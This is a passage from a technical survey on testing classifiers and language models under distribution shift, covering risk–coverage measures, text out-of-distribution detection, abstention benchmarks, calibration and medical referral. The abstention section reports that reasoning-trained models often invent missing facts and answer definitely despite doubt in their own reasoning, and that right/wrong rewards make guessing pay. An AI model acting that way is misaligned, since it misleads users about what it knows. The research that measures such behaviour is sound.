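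A score meant to flag a classifier's failures need not flag every input from a left-out class, because the classifier may still label some of them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and then sees a kind of ape that was absent from training. "Ape" is still the right answer. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, they grouped the classes into broader categories, used those as the labels, and left one class from each category out of training, so the left-out images still had a correct label that the classifier could predict.

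This target changes with every model. Suppose a better classifier gets 27 of the 30 blurred photographs right instead of 18. The target shrinks from 44 photographs to 35, and the precision of the detector that flags everything blurred or new falls from 0.70 to 0.55, although it flags the same photographs. This complicates comparisons between methods that alter the classifier, such as dropout or a different training loss. A method can even score higher by making the classifier worse, if the additional errors are easy to detect.

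The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which Jaeger and colleagues recommend, is meant to prevent this. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and averages the risk, so lower values are better. Take four predictions from each of two classifiers, in order of decreasing confidence:

| Classifier | Predictions | Risk after accepting 1, 2, 3 and 4 | AURC | AUROC, right against wrong |
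|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, wrong, right | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| B | right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.21 | 1 |

B ranks its predictions perfectly but makes twice as many errors as A, so B has the better AUROC and A has the better AURC. For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the result measures how well the score separates new classes from correct predictions. AURC still depends on the mixture of test images, because adding more new classes raises the error rate.

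Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare scores from several fields on corrupted images, new subclasses, new classes, and changes of source in medical and wildlife images. Plain confidence was best overall, ahead of methods designed to detect errors or foreign inputs. Averly and Chao also found plain confidence generally best at separating right from wrong predictions on ordinary and shifted images. No score was consistently best on new classes.

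Averly and Chao also recommend setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions, rather than 95% of all ordinary images. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 ordinary images right, a threshold that accepts 950 of them must let through at least 150 errors, while theirs only has to accept 760 of the 800 correct predictions. Since wrong predictions usually have lower scores, this threshold can be stricter. With it, every score they tested rejected more images of new classes, and plain confidence improved the most.

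Their evidence that robust classifiers are also better at detecting their own errors is less convincing. On shifted images, they measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for identifying correct predictions. A detector that accepts every prediction has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the accuracy $a$, so its F1 score is $2a/(1+a)$. On ImageNet-R, such a detector would score 0.53 for the standard network and 0.75 for CLIP. Some of the relation between accuracy and F1 therefore comes from how F1 is calculated, not from better error detection.

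Even an ideal score may also fail to meet a failure-based target. If the classifier is 60% confident about each of the 30 blurred photographs and right about 18 of them, its confidence is calibrated but cannot identify the wrong predictions. If the blur has removed the information needed to tell the classes apart, no other score computed from the photographs can identify them either. The user can still decide whether a 60% chance of being right is enough to act on, but this requires a calibrated probability rather than just a flag.

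## Text and language models

The same two kinds of test can apply to text classifiers and image classifiers. A review can come from an unfamiliar website and still be positive or negative, or a message can be about a topic that is not on the classifier's list of classes. A language model that writes its answers freely has no such list, so testers have had to find substitutes for left-out classes.

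### Left-out newsgroups and an unrelated corpus

The 20 Newsgroups collection contains posts from 20 online discussion groups. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the ten even-numbered groups. It classified 95.5% of the test posts from those groups correctly. They then tested it on posts from the ten odd-numbered groups and on random text from the One Billion Word Benchmark (LM1B), a collection of sentences from news reports.

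The paper calls the odd-numbered groups "shifted" data, although it elsewhere defines shifted inputs as those whose correct label is a known class. The network has no output for any odd-numbered group, so these are left-out classes. LM1B is an other-dataset test. The experiment therefore tests the same networks on both left-out classes and another dataset, which the paper's image experiments do not do.

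The left-out groups are probably hard to detect. The collection's usual alphabetical order puts similar groups next to each other, so taking every second one splits pairs such as baseball and ice hockey, or cars and motorcycles, between the known and left-out groups. LM1B differs from the known groups in text length as well as topic. The network takes 250 words as input, and Ovadia and colleagues padded shorter texts with zeros. Since LM1B consists of single sentences, most of each input would be zeros, and a network could respond to those zeros regardless of the words.

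Most methods gave the highest entropy to LM1B, less to the left-out groups and the least to the known ones. Only deep ensembles consistently gave higher entropy to the left-out groups. Temperature scaling did not seem to raise the entropy much.

Ovadia and colleagues also mixed known and foreign texts and measured accuracy above each confidence threshold. With equal numbers of both, a system that accepts everything is right about 48% of the time, because every prediction on foreign text is wrong. Raising the threshold helps only if foreign texts tend to get lower confidence than known ones. Ensembles did best on this measure too. Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI did worse than plain confidence, especially on LM1B, so even an obvious change of style does not guarantee low confidence. The results appear only as curves and histograms, so the size of the ensembles' advantage is hard to judge.

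### Why confidence and text likelihood detect different changes

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which help to predict the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. If the two kinds are independent, then

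$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term drops out because it is the same for every class, so a change of background cannot affect the confidence of an ideal classifier. Both kinds of change affect the probability of the whole text, $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$.

A language model can estimate that probability one word at a time. Arora and colleagues use perplexity, which corrects for the length $n$ of the text:

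$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

If the model gives each word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A higher value means a less expected text.

For each known dataset, Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify the text and GPT-2, a language model of similar size, to predict it. They tested both models on 14 pairs of datasets. Two pairs contain left-out classes, one from a collection of news articles and the other from DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts. In the other 12, the two datasets come from different sources. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, Multi-NLI and RTE are tests of natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows ten of the pairs.

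| Known data | Foreign data | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of perplexity | Accuracy, known → foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.789 | 0.602 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.662 | 0.979 | 93.8% → 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.575 | 0.987 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.859 | 0.989 | 98.2% → 88.9% |
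| SNLI | Multi-NLI | 0.756 | 0.967 | 90.1% → 77.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.787 | 0.946 | 90.1% → 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.451 | 0.812 | 75.1% → 82.0% |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | 0.561 | 0.757 | 84.8% → 80.4% |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | 0.765 | 0.680 | 84.8% → 76.5% |

Confidence does better on both pairs with left-out classes, and perplexity does better on 11 of the 12 changes of source. Two pairs are not much evidence for the result on left-out classes, but Arora and colleagues also moved news topics in steps from the known group to the foreign one, and the AUROC of confidence rose as they did. When they instead added unrelated text to film reviews, perplexity responded more strongly than confidence.

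Confidence detects a change of source better than the derivation suggests, because such changes can also make the task harder. Over the 12 pairs, the loss of accuracy and the AUROC of confidence have a rank correlation of 0.83. The SST-2 classifier is slightly more accurate on Yelp than on SST-2, and its confidence is close to chance at telling the two datasets apart. Perplexity separates them almost perfectly, but rejecting reviews by perplexity would discard mostly correct predictions. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be more useful than detection in such cases.

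Perplexity can also perform far worse than chance. Its AUROC is 0.196 on a set of Multi-NLI examples altered by repeating the phrase "and true is true" five times, and 0.045 on another set in which a word is replaced with its opposite. Repeated words are easy to predict, so GPT-2 assigns these altered texts higher probability than ordinary ones. Confidence is only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.516 and 0.553 on the two sets.

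### Foreign text with familiar labels

Li and colleagues present a text experiment as further evidence that confidence cannot detect foreign inputs. They took BART, a language model trained to classify Multi-NLI pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and tested it on SNLI and QNLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of Multi-NLI, four logit-based scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI, where an uninformative score would accept 95%.

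Accepting SNLI pairs is probably not a failure unless the aim is to flag every change of distribution. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, but its sentences come from image captions. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, RoBERTa lost only 4.4 points of accuracy between the two datasets. A detector that flagged every SNLI pair would therefore reject about four correct predictions for each error.

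The measure is also almost useless for judging a detector meant to find the classifier's errors. Suppose a score ranked every wrong prediction below every right one. RoBERTa's accuracy on Multi-NLI is 84.8%, so rejecting the lowest-scoring 5% of the pairs would reject only errors, and about a third of them. If the score caught the same share of errors on SNLI, it would accept about 94% of the SNLI pairs, and a random score would accept about 95%.

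QNLI is a better example of a failure. Each example pairs a question with a Wikipedia sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A question is neither true nor false, so the three labels do not apply in their usual sense. The four scores accepted 82.6% to 88.4% of these pairs. The main text of the paper gives a figure above 92%, but its detailed results do not support this. Arora and colleagues leave out changes of task like this one because users usually know what a system is for.

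### When there is no list of answers

A language model applies softmax to a fixed list of words and parts of words rather than whole answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would write "Canberra" with a probability of 50%, "It's Canberra" with 45% and something wrong with 5%. Its most likely response has a probability of 50%, but its chance of giving a right answer is 95%. To measure confidence in the answer, a tester has to group responses with the same meaning or ask the model to state a probability.

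A language model that answers in free text can also write "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. A network trained on nine classes has no such option when given an image from a left-out tenth class, such as deer. Testers can therefore count how often a language model abstains, but the count depends on how readily the model expresses uncertainty as well as on whether it is uncertain.

Testers also cannot be sure what was missing from a model's training data, as *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models learn from huge collections of images and text, often undisclosed, so a tester cannot list the categories the collections include or verify that a rare one is new to the model. As with pretrained image networks, removing a subject from the last stage of training does not remove it from the earlier stages.

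Questions with no answer are the most common substitute for left-out classes, since any definite answer is wrong. But a model may have seen such a question in training. Many texts say that nobody knows whether there is life on other planets, so a model can learn that response like any other fact.

Invented entities come closer to something the model never saw. If a tester makes up a species of beetle today, no existing model can have been trained on text about it. But an odd name might reveal that the beetle is invented, much as image style can reveal that a photograph comes from another dataset. Once the tester publishes the questions, later models may train on them.

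A question about facts dated after training may concern something absent from the training data, such as a new company, or it may be an old question whose correct answer has changed. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has the same wording before and after an election, but a different correct answer. This is strict concept shift, so a model without access to newer information gives the same answer with the same confidence before and after the election. It can only be cautious about this kind of question in general.

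For language models, the closest equivalent to testing an image classifier on foggy photographs is posing a known task in an unfamiliar wording, language or format. The correct answer stays the same, but the size of the change is harder to judge than with photographs because the model's training data may include the new format. Rewording can also accidentally make a question easier or harder.

### Measuring whether models abstain

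Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions, to test whether language models abstain when they should. They grouped the questions by the reason for abstaining:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, as when someone asks for a dog's dose of medicine without giving its weight.
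- The user's intention is unclear.

Most of these questions resemble the test with left-out classes, because they have no definite right answer. Some of the questions whose answers have changed are cases of strict concept shift. The models did very well on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones.

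Kirichenko and colleagues built three of the datasets from ordinary mathematics and science questions, keeping each original and making a copy without its context. For example, "A baker has 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The two versions share a source, as left-out and known classes do, but the incomplete one is much shorter, so length alone could reveal which it is. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) matches its language puzzles more closely, making each unsolvable puzzle by removing a single example from a solvable one.

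The main measure in AbstentionBench is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked precision and found it generally high. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of 8,220 of these questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable, so always abstaining would give a precision of only 0.447. AbstentionBench used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. This judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

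Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A longer reasoning budget made them more accurate on answerable questions but usually reduced abstention further. The newest models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

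Rewards in training may explain part of this. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* rewards the model for abstaining, with a value between 0.2 and 0.8, and states the level of risk in the prompt. If right and wrong answers still earn 1 and 0, a reward of 0.8 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

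*Abstain-R1* (2026) also trained a model specifically to abstain. The 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions as well as or better than much larger models without this training. Among the other models, neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably improved abstention.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often do not express the difference in their answers. Counting abstentions can therefore underestimate how well a score based on a model's internal state could detect unsolvable problems. By contrast, the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had nearly the same features for dogs and cats.

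Such a score may have to differ from the one that finds wrong answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) divides responses into right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. It finds that separating answerable from unanswerable questions requires a different signal from separating right from wrong answers, so a single threshold on the answer's uncertainty is not enough. Li and colleagues made the same distinction for image classifiers.

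### Asking for a probability

Multiple-choice questions again give a language model a short list of answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished questions with four options each and to give the probability that each chosen answer was right. They calculated a Brier score from this probability alone. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875.

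Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with calibrated probabilities, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5 tended to do better with more reasoning, scoring 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning reduced abstention in older models, because a model can be better calibrated on answerable questions and still fail to recognise unanswerable ones.

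Three of the four categories test known kinds of task: spatial reasoning, mathematics and recall of exact words from books. The fourth is closer to a test on left-out classes, because its questions are about details that a model could not know without direct access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. But unlike in a test on left-out classes, the correct answer is one of the four options, so the tester can measure calibration.

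The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right more often, so they were underconfident. Some options must have been easier to guess than the category's name, "Unknowable", implies. With only 50 questions per category, a model guessing at random could get anywhere from about 13% to 37% right, so detailed comparisons within a category are unreliable.

Other experiments found stated probabilities much less useful. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), models answered scientific questions at length and mostly stated one of a few high probabilities, which did not correlate with accuracy. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that got 13.8% of its mathematics questions right and had an ECE of 77 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91%. These results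 came from different models and kinds of question, so they do not show that long answers make stated probabilities less useful.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on science and general knowledge. This resembles changed inputs with known classes because the questions still had right answers, although the change of subject is much larger than fog on a photograph. Calibration improved on GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper treats a third dataset, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift to interpret separately. *Confidence Before Answering* found that separate models trained to judge confidence did not consistently keep their gains when the task changed to code or factual questions.

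A change of language is closer to an image corruption, because a mathematics problem has the same answer in French and Spanish. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an ECE of 8 points under shifts between groups of languages, compared with 14 for the probabilities the model gave its own words. One version of its method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than those probabilities when fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. Like a temperature fitted on clear photographs, it had learned a relation that did not hold elsewhere.

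### OODBench and common objects in unusual views

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem of proving that a class is new by using common ones. OODBench contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about street scenes and everyday photographs, such as whether an image contains a certain object. The object may be unrelated to the main scene or have an unusual form. The researchers selected these cases in four steps:

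1. Take an image and the name of an object that appears in it.
2. Have CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, score how well the name fits the image.
3. Select the case if the score is below 0.05 or another object's name gets a higher one. Call it simple if only one model meets this condition and hard if both do.
4. Check a sample by hand.

Each case has two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and the other whether it does not. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always says yes does no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

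| Model | Ordinary cases | Simple cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on hard cases to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases to 78.1%. Most of the ten models tested are from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

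The paper calls its cases "semantic" out-of-distribution data but also says the benchmark tests covariate shift. "Covariate shift" fits better, because the objects are familiar and every question has a correct answer.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the cases. Like ImageNet-A, OODBench contains cases selected because particular models, here CLIP or BLIP-2, handled them badly. LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP to process its images, so it probably shares some of CLIP's weaknesses. When Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models, accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points in the four models they tested. But the replacements also learned by matching images with text, so they may select many of the same difficult cases.

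OODBench measures only whether the answers are right, so its results leave open whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

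## Choosing test conditions from the expected shift

Researchers who build a benchmark choose one set of test conditions for everyone, so someone who deploys a classifier has to find the conditions that match its use. The taxonomy of dataset shift helps because each kind of shift changes a different factor. The tester identifies which factors can change in use, finds test data in which they change, and picks a measure that has a correct answer on those data.

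### From the expected change to a test

The way the training data were collected gives some clues about what can change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that examples lost to random sensor failures cause no shift. But when an example's inputs affect whether it is missing, as when a camera stops working in the cold, the result can be covariate shift. A new time or place can change the inputs, the class frequencies or the labelling rule. An adversary, such as a spammer who adapts messages to a filter, can cause any kind of shift.

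Hodge and colleagues list further causes for autonomous systems. The inputs can change because a sensor is faulty, the fog is heavier than the designers expected, or a car built for American roads is imported to Britain. A class can be missing from the training data because examples of it are too rare, too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

| What can change | Test data | Measures |
|---|---|---|
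| Inputs | known classes with corruption, or from another camera or hospital | accuracy, ECE, Brier score, AURC |
| Class frequencies | the ordinary test set, resampled to the new frequencies | ECE and Brier score, before and after correcting the probabilities |
| Labelling rule (strict concept shift) | the same inputs with fresh labels | accuracy and ECE on the fresh labels; no uncertainty score can detect the change |
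| Set of classes | classes left out of training, from the same source | AUROC, FPR@95, OSCR |
| Class and source together | known and left-out classes, each from both sources | ECE on known classes, AUROC between groups |

A tester can simulate a change in class frequencies without collecting new images. If the tester resamples a test set so that 10% of the patients are ill instead of 50%, the images within each class keep the same distribution, as the definition of prior probability shift requires.

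Testing a classifier under a changed labelling rule requires new labels. Diabetic retinopathy, for example, is damage to the retina that doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced form). International guidelines recommend referring a patient to an eye specialist from grade 2 (moderate), according to *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022). Suppose new guidelines also included grade 1 (mild), and 10% of patients had a mild case that the classifier had correctly labelled "no referral" under the old rule. Accuracy would fall by 10 points, but the scans and their uncertainty scores would stay the same. A fairly small sample of new labels would reveal the problem. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, 400 newly labelled scans would be enough to estimate the new accuracy with a standard error of 2 points.

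### Separating the class from the source

Suppose a hospital expects new scanners and may also see new diseases. The tester collects four groups of scans: known diseases from the old scanners, known diseases from the new ones, and left-out diseases from each set of scanners. The table gives invented results for two networks that use low confidence to flag scans.

| Invented measurement | What differs | Network P | Network Q |
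|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, known diseases, old scanners | nothing | 2 points | 2 points |
| ECE, known diseases, new scanners | source | 3 points | 15 points |
| AUROC, left-out against known diseases, old scanners | class | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, left-out against known diseases, new scanners | class | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, new against old scanners, known diseases | source | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, left-out diseases from new scanners against known diseases from old ones | both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

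Both networks get the same result on the usual other-dataset test in the last row. The other rows show that P mostly responds to the disease and Q to the scanner. Q's response to the scanner also explains its high ECE on the new scanners. If its accuracy stays at 90% but its average confidence drops to 75%, doctors will review many scans that Q classified correctly.

The two factors in the table also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. P separates left-out from known diseases equally well on both kinds of scanner. Q separates them weakly on the old scanners and not at all on the new ones, so a test on the old scanners alone would overestimate how well Q works on the new ones.

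To see the interaction in numbers, suppose that the uncertainty scores, on a suitable scale, are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every group. The AUROCs above then correspond to these averages:

| Network | Known, old scanners | Known, new scanners | Left-out, old scanners | Left-out, new scanners | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
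| Q | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

P's two effects add up exactly, and Q's fall short by 0.5. AUROCs can't be added this way because they cannot exceed 1. A network whose disease and scanner effects were both 2 and added up exactly would have an AUROC of 0.92 for each factor and 0.998 for the combination.

### Unseen diseases and other scanners

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bases its test conditions on what can go wrong before an image reaches a medical classifier. A user may submit an unrelated image, such as a hand X-ray to a chest X-ray classifier. The image may be blurred, or show the chest from the wrong side. A correctly taken image may also show a disease that was absent from the training data.

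In the chest X-ray tests, the classifier was trained on ten conditions, and four others served as unseen diseases. Many detectors identified unrelated and badly taken images reasonably well, but none was significantly more accurate than guessing on the unseen diseases.

In one of these tests, the training images and the images of unseen diseases came from one collection, but the images from the wrong side came from another, which may have made them easier to detect. The other chest X-ray test took the training images, the wrong views and the unseen diseases from a single collection and showed the same pattern, so a difference in source cannot be the whole explanation.

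*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses images of tumour tissue that nearly fill all four groups of the crossed design. Its classifier distinguishes dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. It was trained on one type of cancer and one scanner, and the test images include the same cancer from other scanners, other cancers from the same scanner, and other cancers from other scanners.

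The best detector, which combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.992 on images of the familiar cancer from other scanners, compared with 0.534 for plain confidence. It was nearly perfect on a group of images where the cancer, species, scanner and institute had all changed, but much worse on a group where only the type of cancer had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on covariate shift. Comparing these two groups does not isolate the effect of the scanner, because cells from another species may also look more different, so the result on the familiar cancer is clearer evidence for their conclusion.

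Another of their benchmarks shows how a difference in source can distort a test. They trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, then tested whether detectors could separate smoky frames from clear ones. The classifier's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.320, meaning that it was usually more confident about smoky frames than clear ones. But the clear test frames all came from one operation that had supplied no training data, while four of the five operations in the smoky test set had supplied clear frames for training. The smoky frames may therefore have looked more familiar in every respect except the smoke. Comparing clear and smoky frames from the same unseen operation would remove this difference.

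The test images also need to come from the field where the detector will be used. Across the three medical benchmarks, scores based on a network's internal features generally did better than scores based on its probabilities or logits. On ImageNet they did worse, so a ranking from everyday photographs is a poor basis for choosing a detector for a hospital.

### Retinal scans from another country

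Band and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks to detect at least moderate retinopathy in retinal scans. They used 35,126 scans from the United States for training and 2,929 from India for testing. The Indian scans came from different patients and cameras, and were noisier. This tests the networks on changed inputs with known classes, because every scan has a correct answer.

The tests simulate a clinic that refers the most uncertain scans to an expert and leaves the rest to the network. Each cell below gives the results on the scans left to the network when the clinic refers 0%, 50% and 70% of all scans. AUROC here measures how well the predicted probability separates ill from healthy patients, not how well it separates known from foreign scans. The last method is a form of stochastic variational inference (SVI).

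| Method | Accuracy (%), US scans | Accuracy (%), Indian scans | AUROC, Indian scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 / 95.9 / 96.5 | 86.2 / 87.6 / 85.4 | 0.922 / 0.801 / 0.554 |
| Dropout | 90.9 / 97.4 / 98.1 | 86.8 / 88.1 / 88.2 | 0.940 / 0.874 / 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3 / 97.2 / 97.9 | 87.5 / 92.4 / 90.1 | 0.942 / 0.912 / 0.674 |
| Variational inference | 85.7 / 94.5 / 95.9 | 84.1 / 92.1 / 92.7 | 0.914 / 0.938 / 0.930 |

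Without referral, the shift looks harmless, since the single network's AUROC was higher on the Indian scans (0.922) than on the American ones (0.874). Nearly all the methods met the British National Health Service's standard for automated diagnosis on the Indian scans, but only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. Band and colleagues found that differences in class proportions did not explain the higher AUROC. The mix of severity grades within each class could still contribute, because severe disease is easier than moderate disease to tell from a healthy retina.

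The problem shows up in accuracy after referral, so a clinic that looked only at the AUROC without referral would have missed it. On the American scans, referring half of the cases raised the single network's accuracy by 7.3 points. On the Indian scans, referring half raised it by only 1.4 points, and referring 70% erased that gain.

Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, referring patients by uncertainty worked no better on the Indian scans than referring them at random. That is roughly right for the single network but too strong for the ensemble. Random referral would leave accuracy unchanged on average, but the ensemble's rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. The falling AUROC is misleading because referral changes which patients remain. If 90 of the 100 remaining patients are ill and the network gives all 100 a 97% probability of being ill, its accuracy is 90% but its AUROC is 0.5.

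The ensemble still has a serious fault in how it ranks scans by confidence. Its error rate was about 10% on the 30% of Indian scans it was most confident about, but only about 4% on the next 20%. An expert who reviewed only the least certain scans would miss many of the errors.

### A severe grade inside a yes-or-no label

Band and colleagues also removed grades 3 and 4 from the American training data and tested the networks on scans with those grades. This is covariate shift as benchmarks use the term, even though whole grades were left out, because the networks only had to classify whether the disease was at least moderate. The correct answer for all of these scans is "yes", which the networks can still output.

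If the network had to name the grade, the same scans would be a test of semantic shift, because a network trained on grades 0, 1 and 2 has no output for grade 3. High confidence in "moderate" would then be a failure, but a network that only decides on referral is right to be highly confident in "yes".

Covariate shift describes even the yes-or-no version only approximately, for the same reason as with unclear photographs of dogs and deer. If graders would call a scan mild 50% of the time, moderate 30% and severe 20%, removing everything graded severe lowers the chance of a "yes" (moderate or severe) for such a scan in the training data from 50% to 37.5%.

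On the severe scans alone, accuracy is the share of patients that the network correctly refers. It rose steadily as the clinic referred more of the uncertain cases. Dropout reached 100% when the clinic referred about half of them, while the single network reached it only when the clinic referred nearly 20 percentage points more. But the single network and two of the variational methods also made many errors with low uncertainty, which are dangerous because each one means the network would send a seriously ill patient home.

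Band and colleagues expect a good model to classify severe cases correctly but with more uncertainty. This is reasonable for cases with signs that appear only in advanced disease, such as bleeding inside the eye. In other severe cases, the model should be more confident if stronger versions of familiar signs make the disease easier to recognise.

In many tests with "new classes", a known label still applies to the new examples in this way. In the tumour images, dividing cells from an unfamiliar cancer are still dividing cells, so the classifier can label them correctly. Similarly, if a chest classifier gives a separate yes or no for each of ten conditions, the correct answer for a patient who has only an eleventh condition is "no" to all ten. That answer could still mislead a doctor who takes it to mean that the patient is healthy.

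Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans and tested it on CT scans of the same people. They grouped the CT scans with the new classes, even though the diagnoses still applied, because they expected the classifier to be unreliable on them. Since each CT scan has a known diagnosis, a tester can measure accuracy and calibration instead of relying on this expectation.

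### Sixty-four combinations of class and style

Two classes and two sources are a coarse way to describe how different an image is. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the Sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. In their view, there is no exact point at which an image becomes foreign, so a benchmark should measure how far each image has moved. They graded about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, relative to the usual 1,000-class ImageNet:

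1. Combine class names with descriptions of style, such as "a blurry photo of", and use CLIP to turn each text into a list of numbers.
2. Learn a rotation of these lists after which the first half responds mainly to changes of class and the second half to changes of style.
3. Apply the same rotation to CLIP's representations of images, which works because CLIP places images and matching texts close together.
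4. In each half, measure how far an image is from the nearby ImageNet images, and divide the distances into eight levels.

This gives 8 × 8 = 64 groups. To check the rotation, Long and colleagues classified ordinary ImageNet images with each half of the representation. Accuracy was 67.5% with the class half and 7.3% with the style half, compared with 70.1% with the full representation. The separation is incomplete, since guessing among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time, but Long and colleagues take the results to mean that the style half contains very little information about the class.

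They then tested eight detectors with a 50-layer residual network. Detection was best when the semantic shift was large and the style was close to ImageNet's, and worst when the semantic shift was small. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest to the highest semantic level. Long and colleagues also used an image model to generate a second set of images in 51 styles, which covers much larger changes of style. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, for each step up in level.

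| Score | Semantic, photographs | Style, photographs | Semantic, generated | Style, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Distance to nearest training images | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that many newer detectors respond more to style than to class, but the styles in ImageNet-21K are similar to those in ImageNet. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style mostly makes the class harder to recognise, which hinders detection, while a drastic change, such as a paper-cut picture, is enough for many detectors to flag the image. With the generated images, the Mahalanobis distance responds slightly more to style than to class. A test at a single level of style change could therefore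 suggest either conclusion.

A network can partly distinguish generated images from photographs, whatever their class and style. A tester who uses generated images of new classes therefore also needs generated images of known classes for comparison.

### Requirements for autonomous systems

Safety engineers start from the operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues explain its limits using the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how developers trained the network.

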